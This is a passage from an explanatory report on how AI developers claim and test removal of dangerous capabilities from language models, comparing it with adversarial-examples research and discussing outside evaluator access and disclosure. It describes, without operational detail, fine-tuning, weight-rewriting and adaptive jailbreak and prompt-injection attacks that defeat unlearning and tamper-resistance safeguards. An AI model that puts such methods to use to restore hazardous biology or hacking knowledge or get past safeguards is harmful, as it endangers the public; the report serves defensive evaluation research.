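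A release can therefore be justified even when a removal has failed, and a successful removal doesn't by itself make a release safe. Readers of a model card need to know whether the developer is arguing that the removal worked or that the release is justified. In both of these cases, the companies mention removing data, but their arguments for release depend mostly on something else.

### How much other developers report

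Casper and colleagues surveyed documents from the ten organizations whose models had the most downloads on Hugging Face in October 2025, counting only organizations that had released a model that year. For each organization's most downloaded model, they recorded how much the developer had written about five kinds of safeguard. The table shows the results for safety-related selection of training data.

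| Length of the account | Models |
|---|---|
| A dedicated section | Granite-3.3 (IBM) |
| A paragraph | gpt-oss (OpenAI), Nemotron-Nano (NVIDIA), Phi-4 (Microsoft) |
| One to three sentences | Qwen3 (Alibaba), Gemma 3 (Google) |
| No mention | DeepSeek-R1, EXAONE-Deep (LG), LLaDA-8B, GLM-4.5 (Z.ai) |

None of the ten developers mentioned training a model to resist tampering, and only OpenAI reported testing what an attacker could do by altering the weights. Casper and colleagues knew of no other frontier open-weight model whose developer had reported a fine-tuning attack before release. In their survey of image and video generators, only the developers of FLUX and Wan mentioned selecting data for safety, and none reported a tampering test.

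These figures cover 2025 releases. The review appeared in a journal in March 2026, before Kimi K3.1 Pro and other open-weight models from later that year, so it can't show whether OpenAI's test is still the only one. The published accounts of K3.1 Pro do not report another such test.

The survey also measures the length of each disclosure, not its content. Casper and colleagues say it is not a scorecard. Some of the six developers who discussed data selection were describing later safety training, not filtering of the pretraining data. OpenAI's entry counts as a paragraph, but the card omits how much data the hazard filter removed. Stating that percentage in one sentence would have helped readers judge the filter more than the paragraph does.

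A blank entry is even harder to interpret because, as Casper and colleagues stress, a developer who doesn't mention a safeguard may still have used it. They suggest that developers may not be using these methods, may be using them without writing about them, or may be waiting for methods that work. Readers can't tell from the documents which of these is true, so a blank entry doesn't support a removal claim or show that the dangerous material is still in the data.

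Developers of biological models can describe what they filter out more easily than developers of language models can. The Evo 2 paper defines the excluded genomes by the kind of virus, so anyone who knows the classification can work out what that covers. "Harmful content" has no such boundary, so a language model developer who wants outsiders to understand a filter has to provide figures or examples.

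### When the results do not explain the conclusion

The long reports that developers of closed models publish on dangerous capabilities have a related problem. *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (Stein-Perlman, 2025) examines reports by OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. These reports assess whether models are dangerous, not whether a treatment removed anything, but the reasoning has the same form. The company runs tests and concludes that an ability is absent or too weak to matter.

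Stein-Perlman mainly complains that the companies did not explain how they got from the scores to the conclusion. OpenAI wrote that its models were "on the cusp" of being able to help novices with biological threats, but did not explain why it concluded that o3 could not yet do so. By Stein-Perlman's reading, o3 did well on one of its four biology tests and matched or beat human experts on the others. Google DeepMind gave results from six multiple-choice tests for Gemini 2.5 Pro with no human scores for comparison. Anthropic listed thresholds for many of its tests on Claude Sonnet 4 but mostly did not explain what they meant or which ones determined its conclusion.

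The criticism of o3 is also relevant to gpt-oss, because OpenAI used o3 as its main point of comparison. Wallace and colleagues found that the fine-tuned gpt-oss was one point better than o3 on one biology test and worse on the rest, and noted that OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below High. If that judgment was poorly supported, the comparison with o3 is weaker evidence too. But the gpt-oss card is clearer than the reports that Stein-Perlman criticized. It gives expert scores for four of the five biology tests and identifies protocol troubleshooting as the area where the model fell short. o3 also falls short of the experts on both protocol tests.

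Stein-Perlman also argues that companies often fail to bring out what their models can do, so that scores come out too low. The post gives several examples:

- When other researchers repeated some of Meta's cybersecurity tests with better methods, the score on one set rose from 5% to 100%.
- Google DeepMind first reported about 0.15 on a test of AI research skills, then recalculated the score to allow the model several attempts and got about 0.72.
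- On part of another research test, Anthropic measured 0.21 for a version of Claude that METR had measured at 0.51.

Stein-Perlman describes the examples as cherry-picked, because too little information is public for a systematic study. They still matter for removal claims, because a filtered model that scored 5% on a poorly run test would seem to lack the capability, and so would an unfiltered one. Testing an unfiltered model in the same way guards against this mistake, because its low score would show that the test was faulty.

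Some readers of the post defended the companies. One argued that companies can reasonably demand very high scores before calling a model dangerous, because the tests leave out much that real work requires, such as keeping track of a long project. The same reader agreed that Anthropic should have been more open about its reasoning. Stein-Perlman doubts that better reports would much change what companies decide to release.

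### What developers hold back

Wallace and colleagues say they describe their attack only in general terms because a detailed account could help someone repeat it. They published the type of training and the results but kept the fine-tuned weights private for the same reason. OpenAI and its partners also did not publish some test questions, because a future model might train on them and then score well without having the skill they test.

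Both are good reasons, but neither applies to the most important gap in the gpt-oss card. An attacker learns almost nothing useful from the percentage of documents that a filter removed, or from how often it made mistakes. A list of the removed documents would help an attacker, because it would point to the texts needed to restore the missing knowledge. A developer can publish how much it removed without publishing the list, as O'Brien's group did.

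The companies may also have commercial reasons, since the data mix behind a successful model is valuable to competitors. A company that discloses nothing about its pretraining data, as with Kimi K3, can hardly disclose what share of it a filter removed. Casper and colleagues think private developers have little incentive to work on safeguards for open-weight models, because the research is risky and any safeguard will resist only some attacks.

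Publishing a weak result also exposes a developer to criticism. Outsiders could calculate from Moonshot's figures that the removal had eliminated only about a sixth of the model's gain in hacking ability, and Casper and colleagues used OpenAI's paper as their example of a filter that did not work. A company that had made the same changes and reported only that it filters its data would have faced neither criticism. Maier suggests asking other developers, of both open and closed models, for the comparison that Moonshot published.

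## How adversarial-examples research changed the way defenses are reported

Developers of language models have no shared rules for reporting that they have removed a dangerous capability. Researchers in an older branch of machine-learning security, the study of adversarial examples, wrote such rules after most of the published defenses they re-tested had failed. Adversarial examples are inputs altered slightly so that a model gets them wrong.

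Most of this work concerns image classifiers, programs that sort pictures into categories such as "truck" or "cat". If f is the classifier, x a picture and y its correct label, then an altered picture x′ is an adversarial example when

f(x′) ≠ y, and no pixel value in x′ differs from x by more than ε

The limit ε is small enough that a person would still give the picture the same label. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small color pictures, researchers usually set ε to 8/255, about 3% of the full brightness range. They then measure robust accuracy, the share of pictures the model still labels correctly under attack. The measured figure is only an upper bound on the true robust accuracy, since a better attack might fool the model on more pictures.

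### Thirty-two defenses re-tested

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (Carlini and Wagner, 2017) re-tested ten methods for detecting adversarial images. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defenses from ICLR 2018. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) tested thirteen from three leading conferences. Together, the three papers at least partly broke 30 of the 32 defenses.

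| Study | Tested | Broken | Common fault in the original tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and Wagner | 10 | 10, one of them not completely | Attacks that took no account of the detector |
| Athalye and colleagues | 9 | 6 completely, 1 partly | Attacks that failed for lack of a usable gradient |
| Tramèr and colleagues | 13 | 13 | Adaptive attacks that did not fit the defense |

Selective choice of targets doesn't explain these counts. Carlini and Wagner took the first seven papers that proposed detectors. Athalye and colleagues took all the conference's defenses claimed to withstand an attacker with full access to the model, except those with a mathematical proof. Tramèr and colleagues chose theirs to illustrate different ideas, but reported on every defense they selected.

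One of the 2017 detectors caught 98.5% of altered handwritten digits when the attacker didn't know about it. An attacker who did know succeeded every time, with changes only about 10% larger. Carlini and Wagner nearly overrated another defense, a detector that used randomness, because it still caught 60% of the altered pictures in their first attack. After they changed what the attack optimized, it succeeded 98% of the time. This was the only detector they did not consider completely broken, because on color pictures it forced attackers to make changes about five times larger, though still too small to see.

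Strong attacks on image classifiers usually follow the gradient, which shows how small changes to the pixels would affect the model's error. Seven of the nine defenses examined in 2018 failed because they made the gradient useless, for example by rounding pixel values or adding randomness, but did little to make the model harder to fool. One of them, combined with adversarial training (training on attacked images), appeared to keep 80% accuracy under attack. Athalye and colleagues used an attack that worked around the missing gradient, and accuracy fell to 30%, lower than adversarial training achieves alone. The two defenses that survived were both forms of adversarial training.

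By 2020, nearly all papers proposing new defenses tested them with adaptive attacks, which are designed for the specific defense, compared with a third in 2018 and almost none in 2017. Tramèr and colleagues re-tested thirteen such defenses, and all of them failed. Many developers had reused attacks designed for earlier defenses without considering how to change them for the new one. Other attacks optimized an objective that did not quite match fooling the model, so even a perfect search could have missed a working adversarial example. Tramèr and colleagues needed no new techniques to break the defenses, and their attacks were consistently simpler than those in the original papers.

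### The 2019 checklist

Athalye and colleagues had already asked for claims that others could test. Their example claim specifies 90% accuracy, a maximum change of 0.031 to each pixel, and an attacker with full access. A year later, *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) turned such advice into a long checklist. The following items matter most for claims.

| Item | What the developer should do | Reason |
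|---|---|---|
| Threat model | State the attacker's goals, knowledge and abilities, and assume the attacker knows how the defense works | Without one, no experiment could clearly refute the claim |
| Adaptive attacks | Design attacks against this defense, with access to all of it | Existing attacks suit older defenses |
| Code and model | Release the code and the exact model tested | Outsiders can then find mistakes |
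| Clean accuracy | Report accuracy without an attack | A defense that ruins the model has little use |
| Budget curve | Show the success rate as the allowed change grows, up to 100% | An attack that never reaches 100% is probably faulty |
| Varied attacks | Use different kinds, including one that needs no gradient | Near-copies of one attack add little |
| Attack settings | Report them all, and check that doubling the steps doesn't help | A weak attack makes a defense look strong |
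| Control | Run the same attack on an undefended model | This shows that the attack works |
| Worst case | Count the best attack on each picture | Averages hide successful attacks |

The threat model also applies to people who attack a defense. If its developers claim protection only against changes of a certain size, a successful attack with larger changes may be useful research, but it does not refute the claim. The item on code came from the experience of Athalye and colleagues, who spent five times as long rebuilding the 2018 defenses as testing them.

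Evaluators have to count the worst case picture by picture, because an attacker can try several attacks on each picture and keep whichever works. Suppose one attack fools a model on half of the pictures and another fools it on the other half. Robust accuracy is 50% under either attack, and so is the average, but the model's true robust accuracy against an attacker who can use both is 0%.

Carlini and colleagues call the checklist "neither necessary nor sufficient" for a good evaluation. Some of the strongest defenses of the time did not meet every item, and a useless defense could meet all of them. They warn readers not to follow the list mechanically and expect the common mistakes to change.

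### AutoAttack and RobustBench

Croce and Hein (2020) argued in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* that following the checklist took skill, and that some papers that tried to follow it still overstated their defenses. They introduced AutoAttack, a suite of four attacks that the tester doesn't need to tune, and ran it on more than 50 models from 35 papers. In all but two cases, robust accuracy was lower than published, and for 13 models it was lower by more than 10%. They proposed AutoAttack as the minimum test for any new defense.

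AutoAttack corrects a fault that closely resembles a problem with removal claims. Multiplying a classifier's output scores by a constant leaves its decisions unchanged but can make the gradient so small that the computer rounds it to zero and the usual attack stops working. Croce and Hein found a published model with this problem and got a much more accurate result by scaling its scores down. Similarly, when Rosati's group rescaled the weights of the *Deep Ignorance* models, the outputs stayed the same but the speed of the attack changed.

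*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) is a public ranking of defenses based on AutoAttack. Its maintainers run the test themselves, with a fixed perturbation limit ε for each dataset, so that developers do not grade their own defenses. They exclude designs that standard attacks can't test reliably, such as classifiers that behave randomly. AutoAttack flags results that look doubtful, and a separate column gives the lowest accuracy anyone has found with any attack. For the leading CIFAR-10 model in 2021, additional attacks lowered accuracy only from 66.58% under AutoAttack to 66.56%.

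The ranking makes slow progress visible. The best defense that Athalye and colleagues examined on CIFAR-10 in 2018 kept 47% accuracy. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reports that the best model now keeps 75.28% at almost the same ε.

Bunzel also points out that papers on these models rarely report how accurate an undefended model would be. This omission persists despite a checklist and a public ranking. On ordinary CIFAR-10 images, the 98 defended models are on average 12 percentage points less accurate than the best undefended classifier and 7.6 points less accurate than undefended classifiers of the same or a similar design. The second figure is less certain because about half of the design matches across the whole study are approximate.

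### Whether the norms worked

The best-known recent failure is SABRE, a defense that a leading security conference accepted for 2024. Its developers claimed it was three times as robust as the best earlier defense. In *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses*, Carlini (2024) corrected one line of the developers' test code, and SABRE's robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to 0%. The developers then revised the defense three times. Each time, Carlini defeated it on the same dataset with one small change to the code or the attack settings.

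The original paper reported results that should have worried its reviewers, such as SABRE being 83.6% accurate on speech recordings without an attack and 95.7% accurate under one. When Carlini gave GPT-4 the 2019 checklist and an image of the paper, it identified this problem and another impossible result. SABRE's developers had also written that it withstood adaptive attacks, but they were referring to AutoAttack, a standard suite that isn't adaptive because it is the same for every defense. Croce and Hein had offered AutoAttack as a minimum, and SABRE's developers used it in place of the harder test.

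The norms therefore made a bad evaluation easy to correct, though they did not prevent it. Carlini and Wagner had needed to rebuild seven of the ten detectors they tested because they could not get the code. SABRE's code was public, and Carlini broke the defense's third version on the day its developers finished releasing it.

The habits carried over poorly to language models. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) re-tested 12 defenses against jailbreaks and prompt injections (hostile instructions hidden in text that a model reads). Most of the original papers had reported that attacks almost never succeeded, but adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defenses. Many developers had tested against a fixed list of old prompts or an unmodified search program. Nasr and colleagues call this "strictly worse" than practice in adversarial-examples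 research a decade earlier.

Part of the reason may be that good tests of language models are harder to run. A simple program finds better attacks on image classifiers than any person can, but skilled people were still better at attacking language models than the programs available in 2025. Nasr and colleagues recruited more than 500 such people through a competition. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress*, argue more generally that the newer problems are harder to define, solve and evaluate. An image classifier has one task and a correct answer for every picture, whereas a language model can produce any text, and people disagree about what counts as harmful. Rando, Zhang and colleagues warn that another decade of work may bring no meaningful progress.

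They also consider the reply that research has become messier because it now deals with real threats, while small pixel changes were always an artificial problem. They accept that demonstrating a real danger is worthwhile even if nobody can define it exactly, but they recommend using small, formally defined problems to understand defenses. Deeb and Roger's random birthdays are an example, because the experimenters knew exactly which facts they had taught the model and how often a guess would be right.

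Automation may reduce the work that adaptive tests require. In 2020, Tramèr and colleagues insisted that people must adapt each attack by hand. Carlini, Rando and colleagues found in *AutoAdvExBench* (2025) that AI agents could break 13% to 21% of real published image defenses without help. According to *Claudini* (2026), agents devised algorithms for attacking language models that outperformed more than 30 existing ones. The paper proposed such automated research as the minimum test for a new defense.

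### What carries over to removal claims

The case for adaptive testing is at least as strong for removal claims as for image defenses. The adapted attack on RMU succeeded where the standard one had failed, and Qi and colleagues' re-tests of RepNoise and TAR followed the same pattern as the 2018 and 2020 re-tests of image defenses. The checklist's advice to include attacks that need no gradient also applies. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) reports that safeguards built to resist fine-tuning remain vulnerable to simpler attacks that involve no training.

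Worst-case reporting carries over with one change. An attacker on an image classifier can see which attack fooled it on each picture. Someone who wants dangerous knowledge from a model usually can't tell which of its answers are right. Suppose an evaluator attacks a model in ten ways, the ten resulting versions know nothing, and each guesses independently on four-option questions. If the evaluator counts a question as recovered whenever any version gets it right, the expected score is

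1 − 0.75¹⁰ ≈ 94%

For multiple-choice tests of knowledge, the evaluator should report the best score that any single attack achieves over the whole test. If a question counted as correct whenever any one of many attacks produced the right answer, a model with no knowledge would get nearly every question right by guessing.

Open checkpoints may be more useful in research on removing capabilities than in image research, because retraining a language model costs so much more. Rando and colleagues list seven kinds of difficulty and say that all but one, reproducing results, apply to unlearning. Results are hard to reproduce on hosted models because companies change them without notice. A released checkpoint stays the same, so different groups can attack identical weights, as they did with RMU and TAR.

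Tamper resistance also has an early counterpart to AutoAttack in TamperBench. Hossain and colleagues compared four earlier defense papers and found that no two had used the same measure of harmfulness, which made the published results almost impossible to rank. TamperBench gives all models the same attacks and measures, though mainly to test refusal. (Researchers have begun to write checklists for unlearning as well.)

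### Where the parallel breaks down

Image researchers could agree on ε, a limit on how much an attacker may change an image, because an attacker with no limit could turn a cat into a truck, and the classifier would then be right to call it a truck. Changes to a model's weights have no such natural limit, and attackers can choose the data, the number of steps and which weights to train. Rando and colleagues note that attackers also don't have to preserve the model's other abilities if they get the information they want.

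TamperBench's limit on the loss of general ability is the nearest substitute, but the choice of limit affects the outcome. When Hossain and colleagues relaxed the limit from 10% to 20%, their attacks produced more harmful models.

A successful attack proves less when no limit on the attack has been stated. If a defense claims that no image altered by at most ε will fool the model, one such image refutes it. A successful fine-tuning attack can likewise refute a claim of tamper resistance, if the attacker stayed within the stated budget. But it doesn't refute a claim that the information is absent from the model unless a control rules out that the model learned it during the attack. Image research never needed such a control.

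The two fields also treat an attacker's effort differently. Athalye and colleagues write that a defense is not more robust because attacking it takes ten seconds rather than one. Nasr and colleagues would not count a defense as computationally secure if a cluster of GPUs can overcome it in a day. By that standard, none of the tamper-resistant models in the earlier experiments was secure. Yet tamper resistance is by definition a claim about how much work an attacker must do, and a developer may reasonably value a delay. The nearest equivalent of the checklist's budget curve would show how much capability returns as the attacker uses more compute.

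Drawing such a curve is expensive, because every point on it requires at least one training run. In an image test, the tester attacks thousands of pictures separately while the model stays fixed. In a fine-tuning test, a whole run produces only one altered model. At the $50 estimated for the attack on the filtered *Deep Ignorance* models, running TamperBench's nine attacks with 40 trials each would cost

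40 × 9 × $50 = $18,000

For a model with 100 times as many weights and the same amount of fine-tuning data, the cost would be $1.8 million. Few academic groups could pay that, so the largest models are likely to get the least thorough tests. Rando and colleagues add that searching over weights gives evaluators many more settings to get wrong than searching over pixels.

Success is also harder to measure when testing capability removal than when testing an image classifier. Image testers know the right label and can check for it automatically. Removal tests rely on a proxy such as WMDP, or on a language model that judges written answers. Rando and colleagues note that many such judges count any answer that isn't a refusal as a success, and that people without specialist training also struggle to tell whether instructions for a bomb would work. Small pixel changes were a stand-in for real attacks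 too, but Carlini and colleagues argued in 2019 that a classifier that fails against them will almost certainly fail against a less restricted attacker. Recovering a model's WMDP score doesn't support a similar inference about its ability to help someone build a weapon.

Publishing a working attack on a safety intervention that claims to remove dangerous capabilities carries more risk than publishing one on an adversarial-examples defense. Tramèr and colleagues contacted the developers of all thirteen defenses they attacked before publication, then released the code for every attack. That code makes research classifiers mislabel pictures, so a stranger could do little harm with it. A stranger could do real harm with code that restores knowledge of dangerous biology to a popular open-weight model, or with the restored model itself. Warning the developer first would help less than it does with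 ordinary software, because people who have already downloaded the weights can keep using the vulnerable version.

Keeping attacks secret also gives the next developer less to learn from. Tramèr and colleagues suspected that developers tested their defenses badly partly because earlier papers had shown only the final attack and not how anyone found it, and researchers who keep attacks secret withhold even the final attack. Researchers could publish full details of attacks on models that have lost harmless knowledge, such as the Harry Potter books, although a method that works there may also work on dangerous subjects. For dangerous subjects, they could report the type of attack, its budget and the result. Che and colleagues took a similar approach with the UK AI Security Institute's private attack.

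## Giving outsiders the model to test

A reader who knows only the type, budget and result of an attack must trust the developer's report unless someone else can attack the same model. An outside tester may need up to five things: the treated checkpoint, an untreated one for comparison, the forget set or a harmless substitute, the training code, and the settings of the developer's own attacks.

### What each item makes possible

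| Item | What outsiders can't do without it |
|---|---|
| Treated checkpoint | Test the model that the claim is about |
| Untreated checkpoint | Calculate a recovery rate, or try to steer the treated model back to its original state |
| Forget set or harmless substitute | Retrain on some of the removed facts and test on the rest |
| Training code | Check for faults, or reliably repeat the treatment on facts of their own choosing |
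| Attack settings | Repeat the attacks that failed and find out whether they were weak |

Without the treated checkpoint, outsiders can only apply the published method to their own model, and if it fails, the developer can reply that they applied it badly. Che and colleagues trained their own RepNoise model, and the best tampering attack raised its WMDP biology score from 29% to 65%. That is good evidence against the method, but it isn't a test of the weights that RepNoise's developers had released. Che and colleagues posted all 64 of their treated checkpoints, so anyone who doubts the result can examine the same models. Missing checkpoints also leave gaps in later research. *The Geometry of Ignorance* (2026), which looks for suppressed knowledge in a model's activations, has blank cells in its results table, with the note "checkpoint unavailable".

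Most research on unlearning starts from public models such as Llama, so the untreated checkpoint is easy to get. Xiao and colleagues needed it as the target for their attack on activations. The attack raised the WMDP biology score of a model treated with gradient ascent from 35.1% to 64.7%, slightly above the original model's 64.0%. With data filtering, there is no public original, so outsiders depend on the developer for an otherwise identical model trained without filtering. O'Brien and colleagues trained all their models, filtered and unfiltered, under a computing contract worth $476,000, so few outsiders could afford to train the unfiltered model themselves.

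An outsider without the forget set can still attack the model with other text. But if the attack fails, the text may have been too different from what the developer removed. The outsider also can't run Deeb and Roger's retraining test, because it requires a list of the facts that the treatment targeted. If the claim is about a method and not a particular model, testers can apply the method to harmless facts instead, such as random birthdays.

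To repeat the training, outsiders need the code, or a description complete enough to rebuild it. They can also find faults in the code that a paper doesn't reveal, like the fixed order of examples that Qi and colleagues found in the RepNoise tests. However, they may lack the hardware to run it. In *tamper-resistance*, the public repository for TAR, Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) recommend eight high-memory A100 chips for a model with 8 billion weights.

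A defense can look strong against an attack at one learning rate and fail at another, as TAR did in the sweep Rosati's group published in February 2026. Testers who break a model can't explain why the developer failed to break it unless they know which attack settings the developer tried.

### What followed each release

The lead developer of RepNoise uploaded its weights to Hugging Face on May 21, 2024, as *repnoise_beta0.001_2*, under the account name domenicrosati. Five days earlier, the same account had uploaded *repnoise_0.001beta_attacked_3e-4*, a version labeled as already attacked. A file like this lets others check how harmful an attacked model is without repeating the attack. *Representation Noising* (2024), the RepNoise paper, links to the code. The TAR team published its own test of RepNoise within three months, and Qi and colleagues later published another.

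TAR's developers released their code and models on August 7, 2024. On October 14 they posted the model trained on cleaned data and asked evaluators to use that one. Qi and colleagues tested both versions, so they could show which weaknesses the correction had fixed.

The *Deep Ignorance* release was larger, with 18 models. These included the unfiltered counterpart, models trained with filters of several strengths, checkpoints from before the last stage of training, and versions with circuit breaking added. The paper's main experiments used only 11 of them. About 14 months later, Rosati and colleagues used the unfiltered model and one of the filtered ones to challenge the claim of tamper resistance. They rewrote the weights in a single pass over part of each model, without extra data or training. With the filtered model alone, they could have shown that rewriting speeds up an attack, but not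 that an unfiltered model can be made to look as resistant as a filtered one.

Outside tests don't always go against the developers. Sondej and Yang had claimed that CIR, their more selective form of unlearning, resists retraining better than older methods. Xiao and colleagues ran it again on three subjects. In cybersecurity, the original model scored 57.6%. After unlearning and retraining, the basic method scored 55.8% without CIR and 37.2% with it. Measured from the guessing level of 25%, the share of the original margin that came back was

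(55.8 − 25) / (57.6 − 25) = 94% without CIR

(37.2 − 25) / (57.6 − 25) = 37% with CIR

The relative claim held up, although more than a third of the margin returned. CIR also resisted the attack on activations much better than gradient ascent did. The test was fairly favorable to CIR, because Xiao's group was building its own method, MCU, on CIR and reused Sondej and Yang's WMDP questions, accuracy measure and rule for when to stop unlearning. A group trying to break CIR might have found more weaknesses.

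| Work | What the developers made available | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| RepNoise | Code and weights | Outside tests found little or no protection |
| TAR | Code, datasets and two versions of the model | The developers narrowed their claim from thousands of steps to hundreds |
| *Deep Ignorance* | 18 models, code and training data | A challenge that remains unsettled |
| CIR | Enough detail for others to repeat the method | Another group confirmed the improvement over older methods |
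| MCU | A description and results, but no new checkpoints | Outsiders can test the method but not the original weights |

Xiao and colleagues write that they "do not release new model checkpoints, hazardous datasets, or other high-risk assets" with the MCU paper, and in the same passage they recommend combining unlearning with independent audits. They describe their settings in some detail, and their base models are public, so others could train a similar model. But outsiders cannot check whether the paper's own models hide each fact separately, which is the main doubt about MCU.

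### Who pays for a release

RepNoise, TAR and *Deep Ignorance* made re-testing easy, and other researchers publicly challenged all three. A group that keeps its weights private avoids the risk of such challenges. If readers trust its untested claim more than a refuted one, they reward it for withholding the model.

Refutation hurts a method's developers. When O'Brien and colleagues chose defenses to compare with data filtering, they left out TAR, partly because it takes so much computing and partly because of its results in outside tests. Researchers whose careers depend on others adopting their methods have reason to worry about being refuted, and a company also has to worry about customers and regulators.

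But the damage is limited. TAR appeared at ICLR in 2025, after its developers had issued the corrected model. Domenic Rosati, who led the work on RepNoise, later included it in the sweep that broke ten defenses and led the challenge to *Deep Ignorance*. Releasing a model also lets people with no stake in a good result confirm it, which they can't do if the model is private. The fairest way to compare a refuted claim with an untested one is to ask how the untested model would have done under the same attacks, which usually nobody knows.

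### When release helps an attacker

Danger is a weak reason to withhold a public model that has been modified to remove a capability. A version of Llama 3.1 8B that has unlearned some biology can hardly be more dangerous than the original, which anyone can download. Danger is a much stronger reason to withhold three other kinds of release.

If the unfiltered version of a filtered model is also released, someone who wants the missing capability can use that version instead of attacking the filtered one. O'Brien and colleagues avoided this problem by keeping their models weaker than other open models of similar size, so the unfiltered one gave attackers nothing new. A company couldn't do the same with its best model. If Moonshot had also published the version of Kimi K3.1 Pro that kept its security data, removing the data from the other version would have been pointless.

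Releasing the forget set can also help an attacker, because it gathers the relevant documents in one place, and finding them may be the most expensive part of an attack. O'Brien and colleagues released their models and training data but withheld the documents their filter had removed. Those documents came from a public web dataset, so an attacker could still find them, but with more work. O'Brien and colleagues also printed a random sample of 100 of the filter's 6,178 key terms to give readers some idea of what it caught.

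The last case is a new open-weight model whose safety depends on the dangerous capability having been removed. Nobody can recall the copies once the model is released, so the most important outside test has to happen before then, when only the developer can grant access.

### Between full release and none

Testing a method on a harmless subject avoids most of these dangers, but the result may not carry over to a dangerous one. Xiao and colleagues combined RMU with CIR and applied it to historical dates, biology and cybersecurity. Retraining raised the score by 6.7 points on dates, 19.7 on biology and 22.5 on cybersecurity. Someone who saw only the first figure would think the method resisted retraining well. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because retraining ran for 30 passes on dates and 100 on the other two subjects. The method also did more general damage when applied to dates, lowering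 the MMLU score from 65.1% to 57.1%, compared with about 64% for the other two. Still, a developer who reports a result on harmless facts should repeat at least part of the test on the dangerous subject.

Small research models let anyone compare a filtered model with an otherwise identical unfiltered one. The comparison shows what a filtering method can do, but not whether a company applied it properly to a larger model. The *Deep Ignorance* models also lack the instruction training that turns a language model into a usable assistant, and that training could change how easily an attacker can extract knowledge.

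Developers can instead share sensitive items only with people they have vetted. Researchers must register and apply for access to WMDP's biology forget set, for example, and this arrangement has let several groups run comparable attacks. But the data's owner decides who can test, readers without access can't repeat the work, and any approved copy can leak.

Government institutes have more staff and better security than most academic groups, and they can handle dangerous material. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic gave the UK AI Security Institute and its US counterpart, CAISI, several versions of their safety classifiers, along with details of their design and known weaknesses. Those tests covered filters around a model, not the removal of capabilities from the model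 itself. Government testers also may not be independent. Seven of the ten people who wrote *Deep Ignorance* were affiliated with the UK institute, so it would be a poor choice to judge the dispute over that paper.

### Three levels of access

Charnock and colleagues propose three levels of access for outside evaluators (AL1, AL2 and AL3). They wrote the proposal because the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for companies to give evaluators "appropriate" access but doesn't specify what that means in practice. The levels cover dangerous capabilities in general, and the last row of the table applies them to the tests of removal described in earlier sections.

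| | AL1 | AL2 | AL3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to the model | Questions and answers, with safety filters on or off; a version without refusal training; earlier checkpoints | Also fine-tuning on the tester's own data, and the probabilities of output tokens | Also activations, gradients, and fine-tuning with the tester's own objective |
| Information about training data | Excluded topics and sources; sensitive topics included | Same as AL1 | Detailed contents of the datasets and how the company selected them |
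| Time | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |
| Tests of removal | Changed wording and handwritten hostile prompts | Retraining tests; scoring each answer separately | Probes; prompt searches that use gradients; attacks on activations |

With AL1 access, testers can already tell whether a capability has been removed or the model is just refusing to use it, because they can query a version that never learned to refuse. If the earlier checkpoints include one from just before unlearning, testers can also compare the model before and after. They can't fine-tune the model, though, so they can't test a claim of tamper resistance. Charnock and colleagues consider AL1 suitable for minor updates and models that pose little risk, and AL2 for large jumps in capability.

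They suggest AL3 for cases where a decision to deploy the model depends on the evaluation. That would include a company that drops other safeguards because it believes a capability is gone. But AL3 doesn't provide everything needed to test a removal claim. It doesn't require a company to train an unfiltered twin, and earlier checkpoints of a filtered model are no substitute because they were trained on the same filtered data. Its list also doesn't mention direct changes to the weights, which Rosati and colleagues needed for their rewriting test.

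AL2 does not include estimates of how much sensitive data got past a filter. Charnock and colleagues count these estimates as a middle level of disclosure in their general scheme, but left them out of AL2 because no frontier company appeared to have disclosed more about its data than AL1 covers. A tester at AL2 could therefore fine-tune a filtered model without knowing how well the filter had worked.

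More access brings more risk for the company. Token probabilities can reveal details of a model's design, and a dishonest evaluator could use the version without refusals to plan a cyberattack. Evaluators who work for several companies might also unintentionally carry knowledge from one to another. Charnock and colleagues think companies can manage most of this by keeping the weights on their own servers, issuing accounts that expire, logging what testers do and using confidentiality agreements. Some technical options are still awkward to use. Secure enclaves, for example, let outsiders run tests on data they can't see, but they require all parties to be online at the same time.

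Outside evaluators have often had less access than the proposal calls for. Apollo Research and the UK institute had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Companies had offered parts of AL2, including fine-tuning, at various times, and Charnock and colleagues judged the whole level feasible. As of January 2026, they knew of no pilot that gave outside evaluators full access to a closed model's internals.

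Open-weight models have the opposite problem. Once gpt-oss was public, anyone could run every test in the table on it, but outsiders still knew little about the filter beyond the topic it targeted. A company releasing such a model could help most by sharing information about the data and giving vetted testers a comparison model.

Twenty business days should be enough to run known attacks, but it won't cover attacks that nobody has thought of yet. The rewriting test on the *Deep Ignorance* models was short, but it appeared more than a year after their release. Charnock and colleagues argue that outsiders need continued access to the same version of a model, even after the company has replaced it, so that they can repeat earlier tests. When a company claims to have removed a capability, that access would also let outsiders try new tests.

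## Disclosure standards for papers, model reports and regulators

Even outsiders who can test a treated model need to know exactly what its developer claims and on what evidence. Researchers, policy groups and one AI company have proposed advisory standards for reporting this. The binding rules, from the European Union and California, cover powerful models in general rather than capability removal specifically.

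### Advice for research papers

Deeb and Roger end their paper with three recommendations modeled on the 2019 checklist for adversarial examples. Developers should state whether a method aims to remove information or only to make it harder to access. If they aim to remove it, they should attack the treated model to test whether information it learned in pretraining can be recovered. They should also release the treated models and the code.

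The first recommendation takes no extra work and would have prevented much of the confusion over RMU, whose developers described it both ways. The second is harder to follow for some capabilities. Deeb and Roger point out that it is hard to split a skill such as programming into independent facts for their retraining test. A developer trying to remove hacking ability, as Moonshot was with Kimi K3.1 Pro, needs a different test.

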